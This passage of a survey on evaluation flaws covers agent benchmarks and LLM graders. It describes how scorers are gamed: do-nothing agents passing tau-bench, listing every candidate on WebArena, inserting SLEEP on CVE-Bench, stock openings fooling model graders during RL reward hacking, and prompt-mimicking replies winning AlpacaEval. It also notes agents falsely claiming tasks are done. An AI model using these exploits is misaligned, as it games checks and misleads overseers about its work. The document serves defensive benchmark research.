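Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The experiments are better evidence than these counts, because a benchmark loses a point for an undocumented weakness as well as for a proven one, and ten popular benchmarks are not a random sample.

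WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, had two faults in how it matched text. When the scorer searched a reply for the reference answer, it ignored everything else, so an agent could pass by listing every candidate it found on the page. On tasks with no possible answer, where the reference was "N/A", the model grader accepted an empty reply. An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the total overestimate at 1.4 to 5.2 points. The post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by members of the same project, reports that the grader also accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey of 63 minutes.

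CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known software weaknesses. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and gets information from the delay. To detect this, the scorer searched the database log for the command SLEEP but didn't check whether the database had executed it. An agent could therefore pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 points.

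KernelBench tests whether models can write fast GPU programs, and it compares each program's output with a reference program's output on random numbers. This checks the content of the output, but for some tasks the correct output is the same for every test input. One task computes mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. Another task computes relu(x − 2), which is zero for any x below 2, so if the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a program that ignores its input and returns zeros always gives the expected output.

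### Which condition does τ-bench break?

The sources disagree about whether the do-nothing result is a failure of task validity or of outcome validity. The introduction to *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) treats it as a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without knowing the airline's rules. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* and Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classify it the same way. But the findings section of Zhu et al. lists it under two outcome-validity items, both about targets so simple that an agent can hit them by accident. The project's public score table also treats it as an outcome-validity fault, giving τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity.

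Both readings are defensible because they rest on different definitions of the task, and on either one the benchmark counted an empty answer as a success. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, the do-nothing agent completed it, so the scorer was correct and the fault is in a task that needs no ability. If the task is to deal properly with the customer, the agent failed and the scorer was wrong to pass it. The second reading is closer to what a buyer of customer service software would mean by success.

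Someone who blames the task will rewrite it so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing, for example by having the customer ask a question that the agent can answer only after looking up the ticket, while someone who blames the scorer will leave the task unchanged and check more of what the agent did.

### A refusal and an empty reply

No-change tasks are defensible because declining to act is sometimes the right decision, and a benchmark without them would reward agents that grant every request. An agent that is inclined to act also needs some knowledge of the rules to leave the database alone, and one of τ-bench's own experiments supports this. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, or about five tasks. It could have passed 19 by doing nothing, so without the rules it must have failed most of those 19,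 almost certainly by making changes that the policy forbids.

*Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (2026), a blog article, reports on FixedBench, a set of 200 software tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each task presents a bug report for a fault that someone has already fixed, so the correct response is an empty patch. Every major coding agent failed more than a third of the tasks, and some failed nearly two thirds. An agent that does nothing would score 100%, which is appropriate because FixedBench tests only whether agents leave correct code alone. Averaging these tasks into a general score for programming ability would be a flaw, because it would give that agent credit for ability it hadn't shown.

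The tasks are worth keeping, but the scorer has to distinguish a refusal from an empty reply. Zhu compared the two in a conference talk on *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses, while the other returns nothing. The table adds three more constructed cases and assumes that the task has no required text.

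| What the agent does | Final database | τ-bench's rule | Served the customer properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses | unchanged | pass | yes |
| Refuses without looking anything up | unchanged | pass | no, though the decision is right |
| Returns nothing | unchanged | pass | no |
| Tells the customer the refund is on its way, but does nothing | unchanged | pass | no |
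| Cancels the ticket and pays the refund | changed | fail | no |

Looking up a ticket doesn't change the database, so the first four rows all end in the same state. A grader has to tell them apart using the log of tool calls and what the agent told the customer. In a reasoned refusal, the agent looks up the relevant facts, correctly states the rule that applies, and clearly says no.

Each way of checking for these has drawbacks. Requiring a phrase such as "non-refundable" allows accidental matches again, and an agent could say it without looking anything up. Requiring one particular tool call fails an agent that found the same fact another way. A model grader can read the whole conversation. *UniACE* (2026) uses one for τ-bench's airline tasks and instructs it to compare the conversation's result with a list of expected outcomes. The instructions also count a transfer to a human representative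 as a refusal, so an agent that transfers every difficult customer might still score well. A model grader can also give credit to replies without content.

Writing the tasks in pairs takes less work. The same customer makes the same request twice, once with a refundable ticket and once with a non-refundable one, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always agrees then scores zero.

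Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a score of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit consent. They defended their scoring rule as fast to compute and already hard for the models of the time to satisfy, and suggested adding model-based checks of rule-following later.

In at least one case, matching the stored target was not even necessary for an agent to act correctly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines an airline task in which the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a reservation, then offered to book a new one, which the policy allows. The simulated customer agreed, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The database was unchanged, and the agent received full marks. Had the conversation lasted one more turn, the agent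 would have made a legitimate booking and scored zero, because the stored target allows only a refusal.

### Repairs to τ-bench

On the code page for its *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, UIUC Kang Lab announced a patch that stops an agent that does nothing from scoring as high as 38%. The announcement is dated 14 June 2024, evidently a mistake for 2025, since an entry dated a month earlier mentions acceptance at a 2025 conference. The lab didn't explain in the announcement how the patch works.

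The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and HAL now uses the other 26 for its main results. It excluded tasks for wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, unclear instructions and dates in the past. It doesn't list tasks that agents can pass by doing nothing as a reason for exclusion, so the remaining set may still contain some. Some of the faults lower the scores of good agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found airline tasks in which the scorer rejected correct actions because of a data type error in the answer key.

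Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, released a new version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It has tighter evaluation criteria and includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The announcement doesn't mention the do-nothing agent.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, still uses the original scoring formula. It took its airline task from τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, and kept the scoring rule identical so that results would be comparable. A model grader judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict has zero weight in the score. An agent that does nothing therefore still gets full marks on any case with no expected change and no required fact. Flawed scorers are often hard to repair because correcting them breaks the comparison with every earlier result.

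### Testing the scorer with an agent that does nothing

Researchers found these flaws by measuring a null baseline, which is the score that an empty, constant or do-nothing response receives. This takes no model and almost no computing time. The checklist asks benchmark developers to report the results of such trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, earned the point for this, because its developers had reported the results of a plain search engine.

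Testing a benchmark takes more than one kind of null response, because each kind exposes a different fault. An agent that returned nothing exposed a fault in τ-bench, but exposing the short-answer fault took an agent that lists everything. On KernelBench, a missing program would fail, while a program that returns zeros could pass some tasks. In their example report for BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, Zhu and colleagues take a do-nothing agent's score of 0% as confirmation that the scoring is rigorous. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a better null response would be a valid query that never returns a row.

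A high null baseline needn't mean throwing the benchmark away. It helps to report results separately for the tasks that the null agent passes and those it fails. Take two invented agents that both pass 20 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks:

| | 19 tasks that silence passes | Other 31 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 19 | 1 (3%) | 20 (40%) |
| Agent B | 5 | 15 (48%) | 20 (40%) |

Agents A and B have the same total score, but A can do almost nothing, while B does a good deal of real work but often breaks the rules. An airline choosing between them would want to know this. Subtracting 38 points from both scores would not reveal the difference, because the scores would still be equal.

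### Any message at all

τ-bench at least compared the outcome with something. In 2026 an audit at the University of California, Berkeley found a benchmark whose scorer made no comparison at all. FieldWorkArena has 890 tasks, and its validator checked that the agent had sent a message but never whether the message was right. An empty JSON object, the two characters `{}`, passed all 890.

A validator with this fault can be very short. The following one is constructed:

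```python
def validate(message, reference):
    if message is not None:
        return 1.0
    return 0.0
```

The validator function receives the reference answer but never uses it. Any reply passes, even a wrong or empty one, and only a crash or a missing message fails. The score is therefore the share of tasks on which the agent replied at all. Readers can still learn something from τ-bench's airline tasks by excluding the 19 that an agent passes by doing nothing, but excluding tasks doesn't help here because none of them separates a good agent from a useless one. A single test with an empty reply would have revealed the fault before release.

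*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as that audit, presents BenchJack, a coding agent that automates the search for such faults. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code, looks for known types of flaw and then tries to get the highest score it can without solving any task. On ten popular agent benchmarks, it found 219 flaws in eight classes and reached near-perfect scores on nine.

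The 219 weaknesses fall into eight classes, and only some of these, such as weak string matching and gaps in the evaluation logic, concern how a scorer judges content. Others concern security, such as poor separation between the agent and the scorer. Wang and colleagues note that some flaws do no harm on their own. BenchJack deliberately looked for ways to cheat, so its scores show how far a benchmark can be exploited, which can be much further than ordinary agents have exploited it. The team also used BenchJack in a loop that finds and patches flaws. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, the share of tasks BenchJack could pass without solving them fell from nearly 100% to under 10%.

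### Checking what the agent changed

ThinkingBox checks the side effects of an agent's actions, unlike validators that trust the agent's own report. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies a similar idea to office software. It has 224 tasks involving services such as Slack and Google Calendar, and it scores an agent by the changes in the system's state.

In a hypothetical task, an agent must move a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. The harness records the calendar before and after the run and lists what changed. The expected list has one entry, the meeting's new date. If the agent writes "Done, I've moved it" but changes nothing, the list is empty and the agent fails. If it moves the meeting but also deletes another one, the list has an extra entry, and a scorer that requires an exact match fails the agent too.

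The extra entry matters because many scorers check only the parts of the system relevant to the task. Zhu and colleagues found this problem in both WebArena and OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent could damage other parts of the system without losing a point. τ-bench avoids this weakness by comparing the entire database.

Inspecting side effects catches an agent that claims work it hasn't done, but not one that does nothing on a task where the right outcome is no change. The expected list of changes for such a task is empty, and so is the list a silent agent produces. Scoring a refusal therefore still requires evidence from the log or the conversation.

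### Correct work that fails

Strict checks on the final state can also reject good work. *Harness as a Language* (2026) reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Some of its tasks require an action and no answer. Many agents did the job and then submitted a short report, which automatically failed the task. About 14.9% of tasks failed for this reason alone. With a clearer description of what to submit, only one agent in 1,251 made the mistake.

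When a website changes, a scorer written for the old page fails every agent. Zhu and colleagues found that this had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 points. They released a patch for this as well.

The broadest evidence is from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which checked 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures to see whether the agent had really failed. Two language models from different companies reviewed every run, including the screenshots. They disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure on 74 runs, about half the sample, which shows how hard these judgments are even with the full record. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed.

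They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the scorer rejected it, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible.

| Benchmark | Runs checked | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
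| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scorer marked the run as a failure. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, one agent looking for a place to eat ran into a search engine error and then a bot check. WorkArena, which checks particular fields in business records, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but with so few runs its true error rate could still be up to about 12%.

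If the same share of every agent's failures is really correct work, the agents with the lowest scores lose the most points. When that share is 10.7%, an agent that passes 60% of its tasks should score about 4 points higher, and one that passes 20% should score nearly 9 points higher. Simply adding those points back wouldn't correct the scores, because graders can also pass wrong answers. WebArena's text matching passes some agents that list every candidate or say nothing, and it fails some that answer correctly. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so we can't tell from their figures which error is larger.

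## 2024 to 2026: model graders that credit answers without content

Suppose a question asks why a bridge collapsed. The reference answer is "metal fatigue in a hanger", and a model replies, "One of the suspension rods cracked after years of repeated loading." The reply is right, but it shares no words with the reference, so no string comparison will match them. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, describe string matching and word-overlap measures as cheap but brittle, and expert human graders as the gold standard but slow and expensive. Many harnesses therefore use a language model as the grader, and some of these model graders approve answers that have no content.

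### What the grader receives

When a question has a known answer, the grader usually gets three texts: the question, the reference answer and the response. The grading template for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, has a slot for each, according to *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026). Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the grader as a function:

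J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}

Here q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the response. The harness converts the grader's YES to 1 and NO to 0. Their standard prompt instructs the grader to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to return NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A blank reply should therefore be easy to grade as NO.

### A training run that ended in stock phrases

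Zhao and colleagues discovered the fault when a training run went wrong. They were using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earn a reward, to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, set the reward by comparing each answer with the reference. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

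The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. It now wrote only a stock opening, the sort of phrase that introduces a solution, with no answer after it. A single two-word heading made up 94% of the replies. The grader marked about 90% of these empty openings correct.

To see how common the fault was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten content-free replies, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. They gave these replies to ten existing graders as answers to 18,252 questions from three mathematical datasets (GSM8K, MATH and the AIME competition) and two that cover general subjects. Because the replies have no content, every YES is a false positive. The table also includes two graders that the researchers trained, called Master-RM. Its last column gives accuracy on VerifyBench, a separate set of ordinary answers that people had labelled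 right or wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Content-free replies accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 |
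| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | 67.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.0 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.2 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.5 |

The middle column is in effect a null baseline. A program that answered every GSM8K question with the same well-chosen opening would score 90.9% if Qwen2.5-72B graded it and 53.6% if GPT-4o did.

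A grader can judge ordinary answers well and still have this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B was right on 94.3% of VerifyBench but accepted two thirds of the content-free replies. The rates also depend heavily on the dataset, so a grader that passes this test on one dataset may fail it on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% on one of the general sets and 28.2% on AIME, while o1 accepted 17.6% on GSM8K and 0.4% on AIME.

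### Grading the reference instead of the reply

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders solve the question themselves. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored the instruction to compare the response with the reference answer and compared its own solution with the reference instead. If its solution matches the reference, the grader returns YES regardless of the response.

They tested the idea by deleting the question from the prompt, so that the grader saw only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which is good evidence for the explanation in mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, one of the general sets, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also cause false positives there. Deleting the question is also less practical for general subjects, where the grader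 often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the other general set from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task without solving anything. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and trained Master-RM-7B on the whole set.

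Multi-sub RM is the fair comparison because it has the same base model and the same 160,000 ordinary examples but none of the new ones. With the new examples, the average false-positive rate fell from 1.1% to 0.1% and the highest from 11.5% to 2.9%, while agreement with human graders hardly changed. The grader had not simply memorised the ten test replies, since none of them appeared among the new examples. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an average false-positive rate of 12.6%, so most of the improvement over it was already present in Multi-sub RM, which had only the ordinary training but also used a different prompt.

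### Constant replies in head-to-head grading

Some benchmarks have no reference answers. Instead, a grader picks the better of two responses to the same request. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every request. GPT-4 graded this text against GPT-4's answers to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval 2.0.

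Plain constant replies won less than 1% of the comparisons, even when they praised their own quality. An empty answer is probably easier to spot next to a real one. The researchers then built a reply that imitated the layout of the grading prompt, which confused the grader about which texts to compare. After an automated search refined it, this reply had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on the benchmark, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

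Zheng and colleagues refined the reply without using the benchmarks' own requests, so keeping a test secret would not have stopped them. Their attack is a reason to distrust a leaderboard that accepts unchecked entries. It doesn't suggest that honest entries had inflated scores, because an ordinary model is very unlikely to produce such a text by chance.

### Graders in 2026

Newer graders still credit answers without content, though at least some accept fewer kinds of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven open graders on 14 kinds of content-free reply to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind. Another grader, xVerify, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of the problems. The test did not include the commercial models that many harnesses use.

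Training a grader to be more accurate can make this problem worse. One of the seven, R1-Distill-Verifier, is a DeepSeek model fine-tuned to check answers. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But it accepted one content-free reply on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and another on 61%, compared with 37%.

How far this inflates a score depends on how often such replies occur:

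over-credit = share of content-free replies × rate at which the grader accepts them

The harm from a grader that accepts content-free answers depends on how often the model produces them. Lyu and colleagues collected 174,760 responses from a small model before any special training, and only 19 were content-free. A grader that accepted all 19 would have raised the score by about 0.01 points. In the collapsed training run, nearly every reply was content-free, and the grader accepted about nine in ten.

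Graders of agents face a related problem, since an agent can take many actions without achieving anything. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how well graders distinguish runs that only appear successful from honest failures on τ²-bench, the customer service test. Across 25 combinations of grader and prompt, scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The graders did worse than chance because they treated long, complex sequences of actions as a sign that the task was complete, whether or not the agent had changed anything.

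### Well-formed verdicts and right verdicts

A model grader's verdict is also model output, so it can be format-valid without being correct. Zhao and colleagues checked both properties for 15 graders. Fourteen always returned a readable YES or NO, and the other did so 99.8% of the time. But one of the fourteen, the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.90.

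Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested format and correctness in separate stages. They first asked 37 models for verdicts in JSON and ignored whether the verdicts were right. Thirty models advanced to the second stage, which compared verdicts with human labels. Many failed, including nearly all the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The format test could also have excluded a useful grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often left out closing brackets. The researchers kept it only by making their parser less strict.

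Even a comparison with human labels can mislead if it reports only the percentage of matching verdicts. Suppose 90% of the answers in a sample are right. A grader that always returns YES will agree with the humans 90% of the time, even though it accepts every wrong answer. Its kappa would be zero, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that percentage agreement barely separated good graders from poor ones, and recommended a similar chance-corrected measure.

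### An audit of 486,620 grading calls

The largest check of both properties is a cybersecurity study, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026). Ten models each answered 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 graded all 486,620 responses. At least 99.99% of the verdicts were valid JSON with the requested fields.

That does not show whether the verdicts were right, so the researchers checked samples by hand. In a random sample of 80, people agreed with the grader every time. A sample that small could still miss an error rate of nearly 4%, and only 16 of the 80 were open-ended questions.

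They then drew 120 responses from two groups where errors seemed likely: those in which the grader had found no answer, and multiple-choice responses on which it disagreed with a fixed pattern. Two people labelled each response independently and settled their differences. The grader was right on 113, or 94.2% (95% confidence interval: 88.4% to 97.1%). In the other seven, it either credited an answer the model had not settled on or missed one the model had clearly given. If the same error rate held across the roughly 52,000 calls in the two groups, about 3,000 verdicts would be wrong, or 0.6% of all the grader's verdicts.

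A second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. This is some evidence that the grading was accurate, but two language models can make the same mistakes, and about 85% of the grading calls concerned multiple-choice questions, which are harder to misjudge.

Under the audit's grading prompt, the grader must ignore codes and letters that appear only in the reasoning, and must not infer or improve an answer. In one case, Llama 3.3 had to name the category of a software weakness. It first called the flaw a classic example of CWE-79, which was correct, but then contradicted itself, went through several other categories and never gave a final one. The grader recorded "NONE" and marked the response wrong.

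A scorer that searched the whole text would have found CWE-79 and awarded the point. The rule withholds the point even though the model named the right category, because a user who read that response would not know which category to act on. Without the rule, a model could earn credit by listing every candidate.

Berriche and colleagues also count an empty response as wrong and keep it in the denominator. This matters because a fault in the harness can produce many empty responses. On one benchmark, the official settings stopped Qwen3.6 at its first line break, before it had given any answer, so it scored zero. A grader that accepted blanks would have given the model a respectable score and hidden the fault.

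### Why harnesses keep using them

Without model graders, evaluation harnesses would reject many correct answers. On VerifyBench, a rule-based checker for mathematical answers judged only 67% of responses correctly, against about 95% for the best model graders. The comparison slightly disadvantages the checker because VerifyBench also includes answers in words. But fixed rules also miss correct answers to purely mathematical questions. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 verdicts of their own rule-based scorer by hand and found five errors. In all five, the scorer had rejected a correct answer that the model had not put in the required box.

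In a small pilot, Dev and colleagues found that a model grader with a single detailed rubric did as well as non-expert people, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. They still urge benchmark developers to check their graders against subject experts before using them.

Nor do all model graders err on the generous side. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a model grader with people on answers written by GPT-4o:

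| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader accepted only 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were not specific enough. It scored GPT-4o at 62.1%, while people would have scored it at 72.0%.

### Making a grader harder to fool

The simplest protection is to reject empty responses before the grader sees them. Ordinary code can do this, and it can't be talked into a YES. Next comes extraction: one model call finds the answer that the response commits to, and a second compares it with the reference. A constructed version looks like this:

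```python
def grade(question, reference, response):
    if not response.strip():
        return 0
    answer = extract(question, response)
    if answer is None:
        return 0
    return int(same_meaning(question, reference, answer))
```

The first check catches only blank replies. A list of forbidden phrases would catch a few more, but it would never be complete. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of text for phrases similar to their stock openings and quickly found new ones that GPT-4o also accepted. The extraction step doesn't need a list, because a stock opening contains no answer to extract.

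In this version, the extracting model isn't given the reference, so it can't copy the right answer into an empty response. Berriche and colleagues do both steps in one call and include the reference, which is cheaper but relies on the grader to follow instructions. With either method, extraction by a language model introduces its own errors, even on multiple-choice tests.

The last safeguard is to test the grader on answers known to be wrong. These should include both content-free answers and plausible mistakes, because a grader may handle one kind well and the other badly. The content-free answers should also vary, because Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for a single reply could differ by up to 67 points from the average for replies of its kind.

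Checks of a grader should include a separate sample of hard cases. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, checked its grader on 105 responses covering every condition of the experiment, and separately on 45 chosen because they were difficult to score. When a new model replaced one of the tested models, the researchers also checked the grader on 21 of the new model's responses.

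Such a test can be small. If a grader rejects every one of 300 known-wrong answers, its false-positive rate on answers of that kind is probably below 1%. If it accepts some of them, the measured rate can help correct the benchmark score.

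## 2025 to 2026: training gains that were gains in format

Researchers usually measure the effect of training by running the same benchmark before and after it and reporting the difference. The result is misleading if the scorer accepts only a form of answer that the untrained model seldom uses. The scorer then marks many of the untrained model's right answers wrong, so training that teaches the form raises the score just as training that teaches the subject would.

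Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model writes several answers to each problem and a program assigns each a reward, usually by comparing its final answer with a reference. In many open-source training programs, the code that sets the reward also produces the accuracy figure, so the model practises the exact answer format that the test rewards. Even a parser that never credits a wrong answer, unlike the model grader that rewarded stock openings, can therefore inflate a gain.

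### Splitting a gain in two

A strict scorer's result is the share of replies in which the parser finds an answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a hypothetical model solves 70% of a set of problems before training and 72% after. The scorer reads only boxed answers. The model boxes 30% of its answers before training and 98% after, whether or not they are right.

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 before training

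0.98 × 0.72 = 0.71 after training

The reported gain is 50 points, although the model solves only 2% more of the problems.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found almost the same pattern in a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, with a prompt that asks for the final answer after four hash signs. A strict scorer, which reads only what follows the hash signs, showed a rise from 11.1% to 75.4%. They also used a lenient scorer that falls back on the last number in the reply, and split the gain like this:

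strict gain = lenient gain + reduction in the gap between the two scorers

The gain under lenient scoring was 4.6 points, and the shrinking gap accounted for the other 59.7. The gain was 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.4) when scored with Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal. Hugging Face also used Math-Verify to re-evaluate its model leaderboard.

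Rewording the prompt produced much of the same improvement without any training. With the reworded prompt, the untrained model scored 54.4% under the strict scorer and the trained one 74.5%, so the gain from training shrank from 64 points to 20. Because a lenient scorer can credit a stray number, Chang and colleagues also had people check replies in three settings. In all three, the number of right answers rose by less than the strict score did.

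Training a model on one answer format can also make it less likely to use another when asked. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B followed the request for hash signs 95% of the time. After training with boxed answers, its compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. A scorer that looked for hash signs would have rated those four models worse after training.

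### Seven papers with low baselines

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay about seven widely shared papers. Some of these papers reported that models improved at mathematics with random rewards, with rewards for their own confidence, or after training on a single problem. The essay compared each paper's score for the untrained model with figures from the model's developers or from a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had reported baselines that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the untrained model's proper score. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low baselines came from unsuitable prompts and sampling settings, limits on the length of replies, and parsers that missed answers in an unexpected format.

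The best-known of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. It reported a baseline of about 49% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model in a standardised test, and the SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero papers report 63.6% and 64.8%. The table shows the sum of 49% and each reported gain alongside 64.3%.

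| What earned the reward | Reported gain in points | Implied final score | Points above 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 28.8 | 78% | 14 |
| Answers matching a wrong reference | 24.6 | 74% | 9 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | 70% | 6 |
| The right format | 16.4 | 65% | 1 |

By this estimate, rewarding format alone brought the model to about the level it had before training. The last column is rough because it subtracts scores from two different set-ups. One reader of the essay objected that a better harness might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, which would leave the gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be better to test every model under one set-up, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models from the papers had not been released.

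In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, another of the seven papers, the untrained model scored poorly on GSM8K because it didn't follow the requested format. It beat the trained model when it could put its answers in a box, according to a summary of Baobao Algorithm Notes' essay *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. The last step of that problem is to calculate a cube root, about 12.70, and the untrained model already answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts. The reference answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, so the problem can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics. Wang and colleagues write that with some training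 problems the improvement may come mainly from fixing the format, though they make an exception for others, including this one. They also attribute a large part of the gain from training on the full set to format.

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that prompts shift baselines and reported that its results held across several prompts. The team also found that prompting the untrained model with meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards had. This supports the essay's main argument that much of the gain was available without training.

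Format probably doesn't explain all of the gains. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. The training algorithm may strengthen a habit of reasoning in code, the model may have seen the test problems before, or the effect may depend on how strong the model already is. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows a Qwen2.5 model completing a problem word for word from its first 40% and then solving it.

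In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that several widely cited gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared when they matched the prompts, the number of attempts and the dataset versions. They still conclude that RLVR works on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### The same answers through different parsers

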